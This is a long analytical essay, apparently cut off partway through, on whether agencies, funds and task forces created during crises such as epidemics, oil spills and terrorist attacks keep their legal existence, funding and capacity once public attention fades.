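# Whether risk institutions built in an emergency survive once the crisis fades

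## What these institutions are and how survival is measured

An emergency-built institution is an agency, office, task force, fund or industry body created mainly in response to a particular crisis, such as an epidemic, oil spill, bank failure, nuclear accident or large cyberattack. Its founders act during the crisis or soon after it. The quiet years are the period between crises when the risk remains but few people are thinking about it.

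Scholars and officials disagree about what happens to these institutions once the crisis fades. Some expect money and attention to dwindle until little is left. Others think a public body is very hard to get rid of once it exists. A third group thinks survival depends on the rules a body starts with, and a fourth thinks it depends on later politics and how well the body performs.

Survival is hard to measure partly because "survive" can mean different things. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the US Congress targeted science agencies in the Interior Department. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) describes what happened to two of them. The Bureau of Mines lost its personnel and most of its functions. The National Biological Service was also closed, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. A list of closed agencies would not show this difference.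 It is just as common for an agency to keep its name but lose its budget, staff or powers.

### The main forms

The forms differ mostly in who can end them and who pays.

A president or minister can set up an executive task force, such as the White House Coronavirus Task Force of January 2020, by order or announcement, and a successor can drop it the same way. A statutory agency, such as Britain's Food Standards Agency, has its legal basis in an act of the legislature. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) recounts that Parliament legislated in 1999, after a decade of scares over salmonella in eggs, E. coli and mad cow disease, and the agency opened in 2000.

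An investigation board finds out why an accident happened and recommends changes, usually without power to punish anyone. Congress provided for the US Chemical Safety Board in 1990, some years after the Bhopal gas disaster in India, but the board did not begin work until 1998. A standing fund holds money for the next event. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund was created in 1986, but Congress did not allow it to collect or spend money until after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989. Companies sometimes create risk institutions themselves, as US nuclear utilities did when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident.

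These categories overlap (the Chemical Safety Board is a statutory body too).

### How a crisis makes creation possible

Political scientists call the trigger a focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to John Kingdon, who used it in 1984 for a crisis, disaster or symbol that pushes a problem in front of people in government. In Kingdon's account, problems, proposed solutions and politics mostly develop separately. Occasionally they join and open a window, in which people who already have a proposal can attach it to a problem that has suddenly drawn everyone's attention, provided the political mood allows it.

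Thomas Birkland later tightened the definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, and the harm falls on an identifiable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez spill fits this definition well. It broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

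The word "potential" is needed because nobody can tell beforehand which disasters will have this effect, and many have none. School shootings, for instance, get a great deal of attention on the agenda but rarely change policy, because rival groups fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. When legislators do act, they often just give more money to existing agencies. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that single events seldom create an opportunity for policy change, and that experience has to accumulate first. The ten years of food scares in Britain seem to fit this pattern.

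DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 does not meet the classic definition, since experts had expected a pandemic and the harm was neither sudden nor confined to one place. But COVID-19 still led to new bodies, so suddenness can't be a requirement for an emergency-built institution. In both sudden and slow crises, the chance to change policy is short, lasting about as long as the public and the press pay attention, so founders have to settle a body's legal basis, leadership and funding quickly.

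### Four things that can survive

It helps to keep four questions apart.

**Does the body still exist in law?** This is the easiest to check, and most statistical work relies on some version of it.

One test of survival is whether the institution still has money. The important distinction is between one-off emergency money and base funding, a place in the regular yearly budget. Funding can also decide whether an institution legally survives. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) note in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that Congress closed the Bureau of Mines by denying its appropriation. Within three months, more than 1,200 people had lost their jobs.

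**Does it still have its powers and staff?** An institution is hollowed out when it loses staff, money, members or powers but still exists in law. After the 2010 election, press reports suggested that Britain's new government was considering abolishing the Food Standards Agency. The government kept the agency but moved food labelling and authenticity checks back to departments under ministers.

**Can it still do the job?** When horse meat turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to the 2010 changes. Evidence on this question is typically informed judgement like this rather than measurement.

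Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to measure survival among international economic organisations since 1950. To count as alive, an organisation had to meet at least once a year and make some progress towards its mandate. About 52% passed. Another 38% were what Gray calls zombies, which had open offices and some activity but few results, and about 10% were in effect dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic body, went eighteen years without a full meeting, while a dataset that other scholars used still listed it as existing.

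Trade bodies differ too much from disaster agencies for the 38% figure to carry over, though the gap between existing and functioning probably does. However, output is an unreliable measure for a body whose work comes in bursts. An oil-spill fund that pays out nothing in a year without spills may be working properly. Gray accepts that some organisations lie dormant until they are needed, and thinks these are more common in security than in economics. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026), proposes comparing a body's meetings and activities with its own past, and points out that a stagnant organisation can still preserve legal authority and institutional memory for later use. An assessment of an institution built in an emergency would also need some test of readiness, such as an exercise or a check on whether trained people are still on the payroll.

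### What counts as an ending

Even the legal question is hard to settle. In *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) reviewed twelve studies published since 2000 on central government bodies. In the eleven that report the share of bodies that ended, it ranges from 37% to 75%.

The reviewers trace much of the confusion to two ways of deciding when an organisation has ended. Researchers who focus on political control treat nearly every change politicians make as the end of one organisation and the start of another. Those who focus on the organisation itself see most such changes as adaptation, and count a death only when the body disappears. The Dutch air traffic agency, which was renamed in 1998 but otherwise carried on, counts as a new organisation on the first view and as a surviving one on the second.

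The table lists six of the studies in the reviewers' order, from definitions that favour continuity to those that favour discontinuity. Besides the studies already introduced, it includes MacCarthaigh's work on Irish agencies, Park's on South Korean public bodies, and James and colleagues' on British agencies.

| Study | What counts as an ending | Share ended | Share divided by years of study |
|---|---|---|---|
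| MacCarthaigh, Ireland | Abolition; the dominant partner in a merger lives on | 37% | 0.4% |
| Boin and colleagues, US New Deal | Abolition, merger or split | 75% | 1.0% |
| Park, South Korea | Abolition, merger, split or move to the private sector | 39% | 2.3% |
| Lewis, US 1946–97 | Abolition, or a change of name, location and function together | 62% | 1.2% |
| Greasley and Hanretty, UK | Abolition, merger, renaming or other break | 58% | 2.5% |
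| James and colleagues, UK | End of the governance structure | 72% | 3.1% |

The lowest and highest shares are both at the top of the table, among the definitions that favour continuity, so definitions can't explain the whole range. The New Deal bodies all dated from 1933 to 1936 and had some seventy years in which to end, whereas Lewis kept adding new agencies up to the last year of his study. The pattern is slightly clearer in the final column, where the two loosest definitions go with the two highest yearly figures. But both figures are British, and a British government with a parliamentary majority can reorganise the state more easily than an American president can. Kuipers and colleagues say only that stricter definitions "presumably" produce fewer endings. Isolating the effect would require counting the same bodies under both a strict and a loose definition.

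There is a reasonable case for counting a merger or a new name as the end of an institution. Greasley and Hanretty argue that a regulator's reputation belongs to a particular, named agency with a track record, and that a government erases that reputation when it merges or renames the agency. In 2003 Ofcom, a new communications regulator, replaced Britain's Independent Television Commission and four other bodies. Broadcasters could no longer assume that the regulator would behave as before, even where the formal policy was unchanged. The argument is persuasive for a body that depends on its credibility, but less so for a laboratory or a rescue service, where the same people may do the same work with the same equipment under a new name.

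In their encyclopedia entry *Organizational Demography*, Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) prefer not to describe organizations as living or dying. They reserve "termination" for abolition, merger or a split into new bodies, and use "transition" for the wider set that also includes absorption and succession under a new name. Yesilkagit (2021), in *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?*, tested the idea on 483 Dutch agencies and found that different transitions have different causes. If that holds elsewhere, a study that treats them all as one outcome averages over several processes.

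Most of the bodies in these figures did not begin in a crisis. Lewis also left out advisory commissions and offices too small for the US government's official manual, and the reviewers left out non-state organisations. The percentages therefore describe agencies reasonably well, but they are weak evidence about task forces and no evidence about industry-run bodies.

### Hazard rates, survival curves and bodies still alive

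Researchers measure the survival of institutions with a method from medicine, where it is used to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Its two main quantities are the survival curve, which gives the share of institutions that still exist at each age, and the hazard rate, which is the chance that an existing institution will end within the next year. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a primer on the method, explains that the hazard describes the current rate of events, while survival depends on whether the event has happened at any point so far.

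Some bodies are still operating when a study ends, and statisticians call these cases censored. Lewis stopped counting at the end of 1997, so for an agency founded in 1990 and still running then, the data show only that it lasted at least seven years. Excluding such agencies, or treating them as if they had ended in 1997, would make lifespans look too short. Researchers usually count each body as at risk only for the years in which they observed it. A censored agency therefore adds its observed years to the data but no ending. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995, adds 23 agency-years and one ending to Lewis's data.

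Some agencies may never end, so Lewis reran the analysis as if the surviving agencies would last another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated effects shrank but stayed statistically significant.

The yearly figures in the table ignore all this, because they come from plain division. Lewis's case shows what goes wrong. Suppose 100 bodies start together and 62 have ended after 51 years. Dividing 62 by 51 gives about 1.2 endings a year, or 1.2% of the original hundred. But the original hundred are not there every year. If 1.2% of the *remaining* bodies ended each year, only about 46 would be gone after 51 years. The constant hazard $h$ that leaves 38 survivors has to satisfy

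$$(1-h)^{51} = 0.38, \qquad h = 1 - 0.38^{1/51} \approx 0.019,$$

or about 1.9% a year. At that rate nearly two bodies end in the first year and fewer than one in the last, because by then only about 39 remain at risk.

Even 1.9% is too low for the agencies Lewis actually studied, since they did not start together. Some had fifty years in which to end and others had one or two. His data contain 251 endings over 6,550 agency-years, which comes to about 3.8% a year. The difference is large: at a steady 1.2% half of a group is gone after about 57 years, at 1.9% after about 37, and at 3.8% after about 18. (The 62% is itself slightly off. Lewis counted 426 agencies, and 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure that appears in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.)

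A constant hazard rate is a simplifying assumption. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that the hazard for US agencies changes direction as they age, which they attribute to the time politicians need to learn how an agency performs before closing it. The survival curve for the New Deal bodies doesn't fit a constant hazard either, because it drops steeply for about twenty years and then levels off.

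## The view that they fade: public attention and epidemic funding

The case that emergency-built institutions fade begins with public attention. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs published an essay on American worry about pollution, which argued that interest in a domestic problem tends to pass through five stages. Downs called this the issue-attention cycle. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, list the stages, which run roughly as follows:

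1. Pre-problem: the harm already exists and specialists may be worried, but most people have not noticed.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: a dramatic event makes everyone notice, and people feel confident that the country can solve the problem.
3. Realising the cost: a solution turns out to be expensive, and many people would have to give something up for it.
4. Gradual decline of public interest: people get discouraged or bored, often just as some other problem reaches its own second stage.
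5. Post-problem: the issue gets little attention apart from brief revivals.

An institution founded in the second stage goes through its first ordinary budget in the third or fourth. By then the public is no longer frightened, and the founders have lost their best argument for funding it.

Downs wrote mostly about the public, though, and Peters and Hogwood complain that his essay leaves it unclear whether government acts before or after people realize the costs. Concluding that an agency will shrink when voters lose interest requires the further claim that politicians neglect what voters neglect.

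### What voters reward

Some of the best evidence for that claim comes from US natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared presidential votes across some 3,100 counties in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal disaster spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning, and added up each kind over the three years before an election. In slightly simplified form, they estimated

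$$V_{ct} = \gamma_c + \eta_t + \beta_1 D_{ct} + \beta_2 R_{ct} + \beta_3 P_{ct} + \beta_4 V_{c,t-1} + u_{ct}$$

$V_{ct}$ is the vote share of the president's party in county $c$ at election $t$, and $D$, $R$ and $P$ are disaster damage, relief and preparedness spending per person, on a logarithmic scale. $\gamma_c$ controls for permanent differences between counties, such as being on a flood plain, $\eta_t$ controls for anything that affected the whole country that year, and $u_{ct}$ is the error. So the estimates come from comparing each county with itself in election cycles when it got more or less money than usual.

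When a county's relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending won no votes. In the basic model its coefficient was −0.11, with a standard error of 0.087. The top of the 95% interval is about 0.06, far below the coefficient of 0.35 for relief, so noisy data don't explain the null result.

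Federal spending also favored relief over preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year, and the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, all in 2008 prices. Yet preparedness seems to have saved money. Counties that had received more preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles suffered less damage in the current one, and Healy and Malhotra calculate that each dollar of this spending saved $7.37 over one four-year cycle. Assuming 4% interest and 6% annual depreciation of the projects, each dollar saved about $15 over the projects' lifetime.

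The $15 figure is imprecise, since the standard error on the underlying estimate gives a range of about $3 to $27. It is also an average over the projects that officials chose to fund. If they chose the most urgent ones, the next dollar would save less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. Still, even at $3 saved per dollar, officials who don't spend the money are missing a good return.

Fading attention does not fully explain how these voters behaved. Relief won votes only when it went straight to individuals. Relief that paid for shared things, such as clearing debris, did no better than preparedness. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, as well as the largest ones. They rewarded direct payments, which is arguably worse news for a standing institution than forgetting would be, because most of what it produces is a shared benefit,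 during the crisis as well as after it.

The study is limited evidence about institutions. The $\eta_t$ term removes anything that affects every county at once, which would include most of a national agency's effect, and the damage data cover storms, floods and earthquakes rather than epidemics. Voters may also be open to persuasion. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research by Bechtel and others that traced opposition to missing or mistaken information about the benefits rather than to a lack of first-hand experience of disaster.

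The spending data also show a new crisis displacing an old one, as in Downs's fourth stage. Preparedness spending on natural hazards fell from $1.59 a person in the cycle before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the cycle before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute this to a shift towards terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If one counts the firefighting grants that came with the shift, preparedness spending rose to $3.55 a person.

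### How one-off money runs out

Voters' indifference matters more because crisis money usually doesn't last. In the United States, this is because Congress responds to an epidemic with a supplemental appropriation, a separate sum for that event. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) separates these sums from the CDC's core budget, which pays for the agency's main programmes and which Congress largely decides each year. It does so because supplementals aren't intended to cover regular operating expenses.

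The core budget stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from fiscal year 2011 to fiscal year 2021, a period that includes Ebola, Zika and the first year of COVID-19. (A US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.) Congress raised it in 2022 and 2023 and has held it roughly flat since, at $9.2 billion in 2026. After inflation, the increases that followed COVID-19 have not lifted the budget above its old range. Consumer prices rose about 19% between 2021 and 2025 alone, so the 2026 budget is worth at most $7.8 billion in 2021 money.

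In fiscal year 2023 the CDC committed more than $12.5 billion in public health grants, of which over $5.8 billion was for COVID-19. A health department that hires an epidemiologist on a COVID-19 grant can keep that person after the grant ends only if the regular budget can cover the salary, and the regular budget hasn't grown to do so.

Some of these grants ended early. In March 2025 the US health department, HHS, announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion of the CDC's pandemic-era money, as McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman (2026) recount in *Ready or Not*. The largest part, about $8.9 billion, supported disease surveillance and laboratories that states used for routine work as well as emergencies. Courts blocked the terminations for the states that sued, and the litigation was still going on at the end of the year. The money would have run out eventually, but a good deal of ordinary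 public health work had come to depend on it.

### "Panic and neglect"

People in global health call this pattern "panic and neglect". The online magazine Think Global Health quotes a 2017 World Bank report that used the phrase to describe the world's approach to pandemics. Governments were "throwing money and resources at the problem when a serious outbreak occurs", then failing to fund preparedness once the outbreak left the headlines.

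The report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, came from a working group on preparedness finance chaired by Peter Sands, a former chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered who went on to run the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, also used the phrase "panic and neglect" in 2018, when the Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a board to monitor preparedness. The phrase's origin is unclear. Most of the people who spread it were asking governments for money at the time. They could still be right, but their interest in the funding is a good reason to check the claim against budgets.

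### US preparedness grants since 2001

The longest run of figures covers two US programmes. Public Health Emergency Preparedness gives grants to state and local health departments, and the Hospital Preparedness Program gives them to hospitals and the groups hospitals form to handle disasters. Both grew out of the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Until then, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, separate specialist programmes did most preparedness work.

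The money arrived quickly, with President George W. Bush signing a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill in January 2002. The bill set aside $1.1 billion for preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity. Public health laboratories hired staff, bought equipment and arranged to be available around the clock. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of such laboratories, calls the spending a "brief surge".

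The table follows the two programmes from there. The figures for 2003 and 2023 come from fact sheets by an advocacy group, Trust for America's Health (2023, 2024). Those for 2013 are awards to states, from HHS's *FY2013 PHEP Funding*. For 2016, the public health figure comes from Homeland Security Today's *States’ Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts* and the hospital figure from HHS's *FY 2016 PHSSEF Operating Plan*. The latest public health figure comes from McKillop and colleagues, and the latest hospital figure from ASPR (2026), the HHS agency that runs the hospital programme. Amounts in 2023 dollars are converted using the US consumer price index and rounded to the nearest ten million.

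| Fiscal year | Recent crisis | Public health grants ($m) | In 2023 dollars | Hospital programme ($m) | In 2023 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Anthrax, SARS | 918 | 1,520 | 515 | 850 |
| 2013 | H1N1 influenza | 584 | 760 | 332 | 430 |
| 2016 | Ebola | 651 | 830 | 255 | 320 |
| 2023 | COVID-19 | 735 | 735 | 305 (wider budget line) | 305 |
| 2026 | None of that size | 735 | under 700 | 240 | under 230 |

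Neither programme has come near its early peak again. Public health grants are worth less than half what they were in 2003, and hospital grants little more than a quarter.

Individual crises are surprisingly hard to see in the funding figures. SARS came in 2003, when funding was already at its peak because of anthrax. Washington sent separate emergency grants for the 2009 H1N1 pandemic on top of the regular funding, as *Changes in public health preparedness services provided to local health departments* notes in its account of North Carolina. The two regular programmes then kept shrinking. Yale New Haven Health (2014) put their combined funding at $1.046 billion in 2012 and $988 million in 2013 (HHS's own total for 2013 is lower, at $916 million).

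Congress cut the hospital programme by about a third in fiscal year 2014, according to Trust for America's Health (2018). That same year, Ebola spread through West Africa and reached a hospital in Dallas. Congress did not reverse the cut in 2015 or 2016; HHS's operating plan lists hospital grants of $254.555 million in both years.

Public health grants did rise after COVID-19, from $651 million in 2016 to $735 million in 2023, but this 13% increase was smaller than the 27% rise in prices over the same period. Hospital grants fell even before adjusting for inflation, from $255 million in 2016 to $240 million in both 2025 and 2026. The budget line that includes them rose to $305 million and then $307 million, but Trust for America's Health's *Hospital Preparedness Program / Health Care Readiness and Recovery (HCRR)* (2026) explains that the newer line also funds regional disaster networks and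 centres for patients with diseases such as Ebola.

Much of this decline happened without anyone voting for a cut, because Congress repeated the previous year's funding and inflation reduced its value. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes sixteen years of support for the programmes from both parties and from Presidents Bush and Obama. The decline despite this support is probably the best evidence for the fading view, because politicians can sincerely support a programme and still let its funding shrink if nobody presses them for an increase.

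The events of 2025 and 2026 are different. The president's 2026 budget proposed cutting the CDC by about half and, according to ASPPH's *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis*, the public health preparedness grants by 52%. Congress refused, and in February 2026 it kept the grants at $735 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also wrote the CDC's detailed funding tables into law, most of which had previously appeared only in the reports that accompany spending bills. The president has since asked for a core CDC budget of $5.5 billion for 2027.

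The administration wanted the cuts for policy reasons, and members of Congress defended a preparedness budget in a year without a major epidemic, which is not what one would expect from Healy and Malhotra's results. Neither looks much like a result of fading public interest. The defence was only partly effective. HHS released most of the 2025 hospital money almost three months late, according to Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025), and by May 2026 the CDC had about 28% fewer staff than in late 2024, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026).

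### International money

Aid for pandemic preparedness is harder to track, largely because researchers disagree about what to count. Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, who use a narrow definition, reported in Think Global Health that donors gave $6.5 billion between 1990 and 2021, or about $200 million a year. This was less than one cent of every dollar of health aid. *Follow the money*, a study of finance for global health security, uses a much wider definition and reports more than $165 billion for 2016 to 2022, or about $24 billion a year.

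The more than hundredfold gap lies in what the two figures count rather than in their data. The larger figure includes general capacity-building, and only about half of it matches the Joint External Evaluation, a WHO checklist of what a country needs to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Even that half, about $12 billion a year, includes immunisation and health-worker training, much of which donors would presumably fund without any concern for pandemic preparedness.

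The $6.5 billion is a single total for 32 years, so it supports a charge of neglect but can't show a rise after SARS or a fall after H1N1. *Follow the money* tracks funding over time and shows that it was steady. This counts against the fading view, because funding should have declined from 2016 to 2019, the quiet years after the West African Ebola epidemic, if that view were right. But the series begins when that emergency was nearly over, so it can't show how far funding had already dropped. It also ends in 2022, so it is little guide to what happened to preparedness in 2025, when health aid of all kinds fell by roughly a fifth, mainly because the United States withdrew money.

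The World Bank tried to avoid this pattern by arranging money in advance. Its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility opened in 2017 and transferred $425 million of risk to private investors through bonds and similar contracts. Donors paid most of the generous interest the investors received. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their capital, and the money would go to poor countries.

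The bonds had strict payout conditions. Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020 without triggering them, because it did not kill enough people in a second country (a smaller cash fund within the facility did pay out). COVID-19 met the conditions only at the end of March 2020, after WHO had called it a pandemic. The payout was about $196 million for 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The Bank dropped its plans for a second round of bonds, and the facility closed in 2021.

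The facility's founding design and performance explain its closure better than fading public attention does. It closed in the middle of a pandemic, when attention was very high, after heavy criticism that it had paid too little too late.

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, instead gives grants for laboratories, surveillance and staff before an outbreak. WHO and the Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion a year in extra international finance, and a panel working for the G20 group of large economies had asked donors for $75 billion over five years, or $15 billion a year. Donors initially gave the fund about $2 billion, less than a fifth of the lower figure for a single year.

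Donors made these pledges while COVID-19 was still killing people. This was the "panic" half of the cycle in the slogan, when money should be plentiful. There was plenty for vaccines, tests and treatment, but much less for preparing for the next pandemic. This matches Healy and Malhotra's finding about relief and preparedness, and it suggests that some preparedness bodies are short of money from the start and never receive a surge of funding that could later fade.

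### Does spending return to its old level?

Peters and Hogwood quote Downs's 1972 essay as saying that problems that have been through all five stages almost always keep "a higher average level of attention, public effort, and general concern" than problems the public has yet to discover. So although Downs called the process a cycle, he did not predict a return to the starting point. By then there is also an organisation that works mainly on the issue and can fight for its budget.

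Peters and Hogwood tested this by counting changes to organisations instead of money. They recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation. They then sorted these by policy area and looked for the busiest decade in each. In five areas (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport), the busiest decade had enough years on both sides to compare. On average, activity in these areas was 66% higher after the peak than before it, and Peters and Hogwood called the cycle "asymmetric".

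The 66% figure should be treated with some caution because Peters and Hogwood's "1930s" began in March 1933 and their "1970s" ran until mid-1982, which gave the later period more time for events to occur. When their counts are divided by the number of years, four of the areas still show a rise, but transport falls from about 2.2 changes a year before its peak decade to 1.8 after it. The events also include closures, so a high count can mean that government is dismantling organizations. Peters and Hogwood respond that the number of new organizations also tended to be higher after the peak.

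The US preparedness grants partly fit this asymmetric picture. Almost nothing comparable existed before 2002, so even the shrunken programmes of 2026 are a large and lasting gain from the anthrax attacks. Trust for America's Health, which lobbies for more funding, finds a steep fall because it measures from the 2003 peak, but measuring from 2000 would show an enormous rise. Both comparisons are correct, so people who disagree about whether the money "faded" can easily end up arguing about the starting year.

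Later crises, including Ebola and COVID-19, did not bring a similar increase. In 2023 dollars, combined funding for the two programmes was about $1.15 billion in 2016, before COVID-19, and less than $925 million in 2026, several years after it. Each emergency brought new money, but it was provided separately from the regular programmes, and very little of it ended up in them.

Other parts of the same budget kept their gains. HHS's operating plan for 2016 also covers the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. In 2015 the authority had $415 million plus $58 million in one-off Ebola money. A year later the Ebola money was gone, but the rest had grown to $512 million, and by 2026 the total was about $1.1 billion. Project BioShield, which buys the finished products, went from $510 million in 2016 to $850 million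 in 2026. Both grew faster than prices, which rose by about a third between 2016 and 2025. Preparedness funding therefore faded in only part of the budget.

Preparedness law has grown in a similar way. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024) traces a statute that Congress passed in 2006, after terrorism, hurricanes and a scare over bird flu. Congress renewed it in 2013 with additions prompted by H1N1, and in 2019 with more prompted by Ebola and Zika. After COVID-19, a separate law of December 2022 made some additions, including a White House pandemic office, but many provisions of the main act expired in September 2023. Congress was still debating a full renewal in mid-2024, although one would expect COVID-19 to have prompted the largest renewal of all. It kept paying for the preparedness grants anyway, so an expired authorisation evidently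 doesn't stop the money, at least for a while.

The usual counterexample abroad is CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which Norway, Germany, Japan, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust launched in January 2017 with $460 million. During the Ebola epidemic, promising vaccines were unfinished because no company could expect to profit from them. CEPI was created to develop such vaccines between outbreaks. The UN's Ebola mission closed in 2015, but CEPI was still operating in January 2020 and began funding COVID-19 vaccines within weeks of the first reports from Wuhan.

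CEPI shows that a crisis can leave behind a body that works through the quiet years and is ready for the next emergency. It is weaker evidence that such a body will get enough funding. In 2022 CEPI asked for $3.5 billion for its next five years, and donors at its pledging summit promised about $1.5 billion, which was less than half of its request but over three times its starting sum. CEPI is also only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded. To find out how typical it is, a study would have to list everything that governments and foundations set up after Ebola and count what remained by 2020.

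Budget records could settle more of this question than they have so far. A useful series would start well before 2001, use one definition throughout, adjust for inflation, and separate base funding from emergency money in every year. Researchers could then compare the low point before each crisis with the low point after it, ignoring the peaks. If the low points stay level, "panic and neglect" is an accurate description. If each is higher than the last, crises build lasting capacity, though less than people hoped for at the time. The US grants offer two such comparisons, a large rise after 2001 and a fall after COVID-19. The second is provisional because the decline may not be over.

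Tracking jobs would help even more. If a state health department hired a hundred people on COVID-19 grants, the number whose salaries had moved into the regular budget five years later would directly show how much of the emergency response had become a lasting institution.

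## The view that they stay: why agencies outlive their emergencies

Anthony Downs wrote in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), five years before his essay on fading attention, that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". Kuipers and colleagues treat this as the classic statement of the idea. It is compatible with his later claim about attention, because voters can lose interest in a problem while the office that deals with it keeps its staff and its budget line.

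Downs thought a new bureau was in danger until it had grown large enough to be useful and had regular dealings with people who relied on it. After that, closing it would hurt those people and its employees a good deal but save each taxpayer very little.

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman described many forces that protect government agencies, as well as forces that threaten them. If a statute created an agency, only another statute can properly end it, and the congressional committees that oversee it tend to defend it. Legislators mostly argue about changes to last year's budget and seldom ask whether a whole agency should exist. An agency's staff want to keep their jobs, and its clients and the professions that work with it will lobby on its behalf. Being large also helps an agency survive.

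Kaufman also listed threats to an agency's survival, namely competition from other agencies, hostile new leaders and the chance that its task becomes obsolete. Lewis follows Kaufman in saying that opponents who failed to stop an agency's creation may try to destroy it once they gain power. Obsolescence seems to take effect slowly. Boin and colleagues mention a federal helium reserve, set up in the 1920s to supply airships, that still existed in 1995.

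An institution built in an emergency starts with only some of this protection. It may have a statute, but it has no long-standing clients, and its first budget is often one-off money rather than funding that legislators renew out of habit.

### Kaufman's count

Kaufman found that of the 175 organisations inside US executive departments in 1923, 27 (about 15%) had disappeared by 1973. This did not surprise free-market critics of bureaucracy. *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, a review in Reason, read Kaufman as answering yes to the question in its title.

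Kaufman was more careful than that, and admitted that the pilot study's selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". A loss of 15% over fifty years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 0.3% a year, less than a tenth of the 3.8% for Lewis's agencies. Lewis's broader definition of an ending is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Kaufman's choice of agencies probably explains more of the high survival rate he found. Boin and colleagues point out that his organisations mostly carried out core functions of the state, which governments always need. Kaufman also left out bodies outside the executive departments, and Lewis cites earlier work suggesting that agencies inside departments survive more easily.

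A more serious problem here is that Kaufman compares lists from two dates. An agency founded in 1933 and closed in 1945 appears in neither list, so his method doesn't count its death. Many crisis bodies opened and closed between the two dates. The War Production Board, which controlled industrial materials in the Second World War, lasted from 1942 to 1945, and the Office of Price Administration, which ran rationing and price controls, closed in 1947. Kaufman's 15% is reasonable evidence about the old departments of the federal government but almost none about institutions built in an emergency, since the method would miss most of those that closed quickly.

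### Does age itself protect?

Downs's claim has held up better than the 15% figure. Five of the studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed tested whether older bodies were more likely to survive. Four found that they were, and one found no effect.

The early years fit this view less well. *Political Learning from Rare Events* finds that US agencies' risk of termination rises until about five years after they start work, then falls. Kuipers and colleagues describe a similar honeymoon, which lasts while the founders are still in office and willing to protect what they made. For a body created in a crisis, public attention may also have faded by about the fifth year.

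It is also unclear whether age itself protects agencies. Suppose a government creates 100 agencies, half with a constant 10% chance of closing each year and half with a constant 1% chance. In the first year the average risk is 5.5%. After twenty years, about 6 of the higher-risk agencies and 41 of the lower-risk ones are left, and the average risk has fallen to about 2.2%, although no agency has become safer.

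Real data could reflect both a protective effect of age and the early closure of fragile institutions. The difference matters to anyone trying to keep a new institution open through its first decade. If age itself protects institutions, keeping the new one open long enough might be sufficient, but if fragile institutions simply close first, a fragile one would still be fragile at the end of the decade.

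### The ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grew in the twentieth century largely through a series of crises, above all the two world wars and the Great Depression, and never fully gave back what it had gained.

In Higgs's account the government grows at some ordinary rate before the crisis. It then expands suddenly, stays large for as long as the emergency lasts, and shrinks when the emergency ends. Ordinary growth resumes, but from a higher level than the old path would have reached by then. If $G_0$ is the government's size just before the crisis and $g$ its earlier growth rate, the ratchet requires that

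$$G(t) > G_0(1+g)^t$$

at every later time $t$, at least until another crisis comes.

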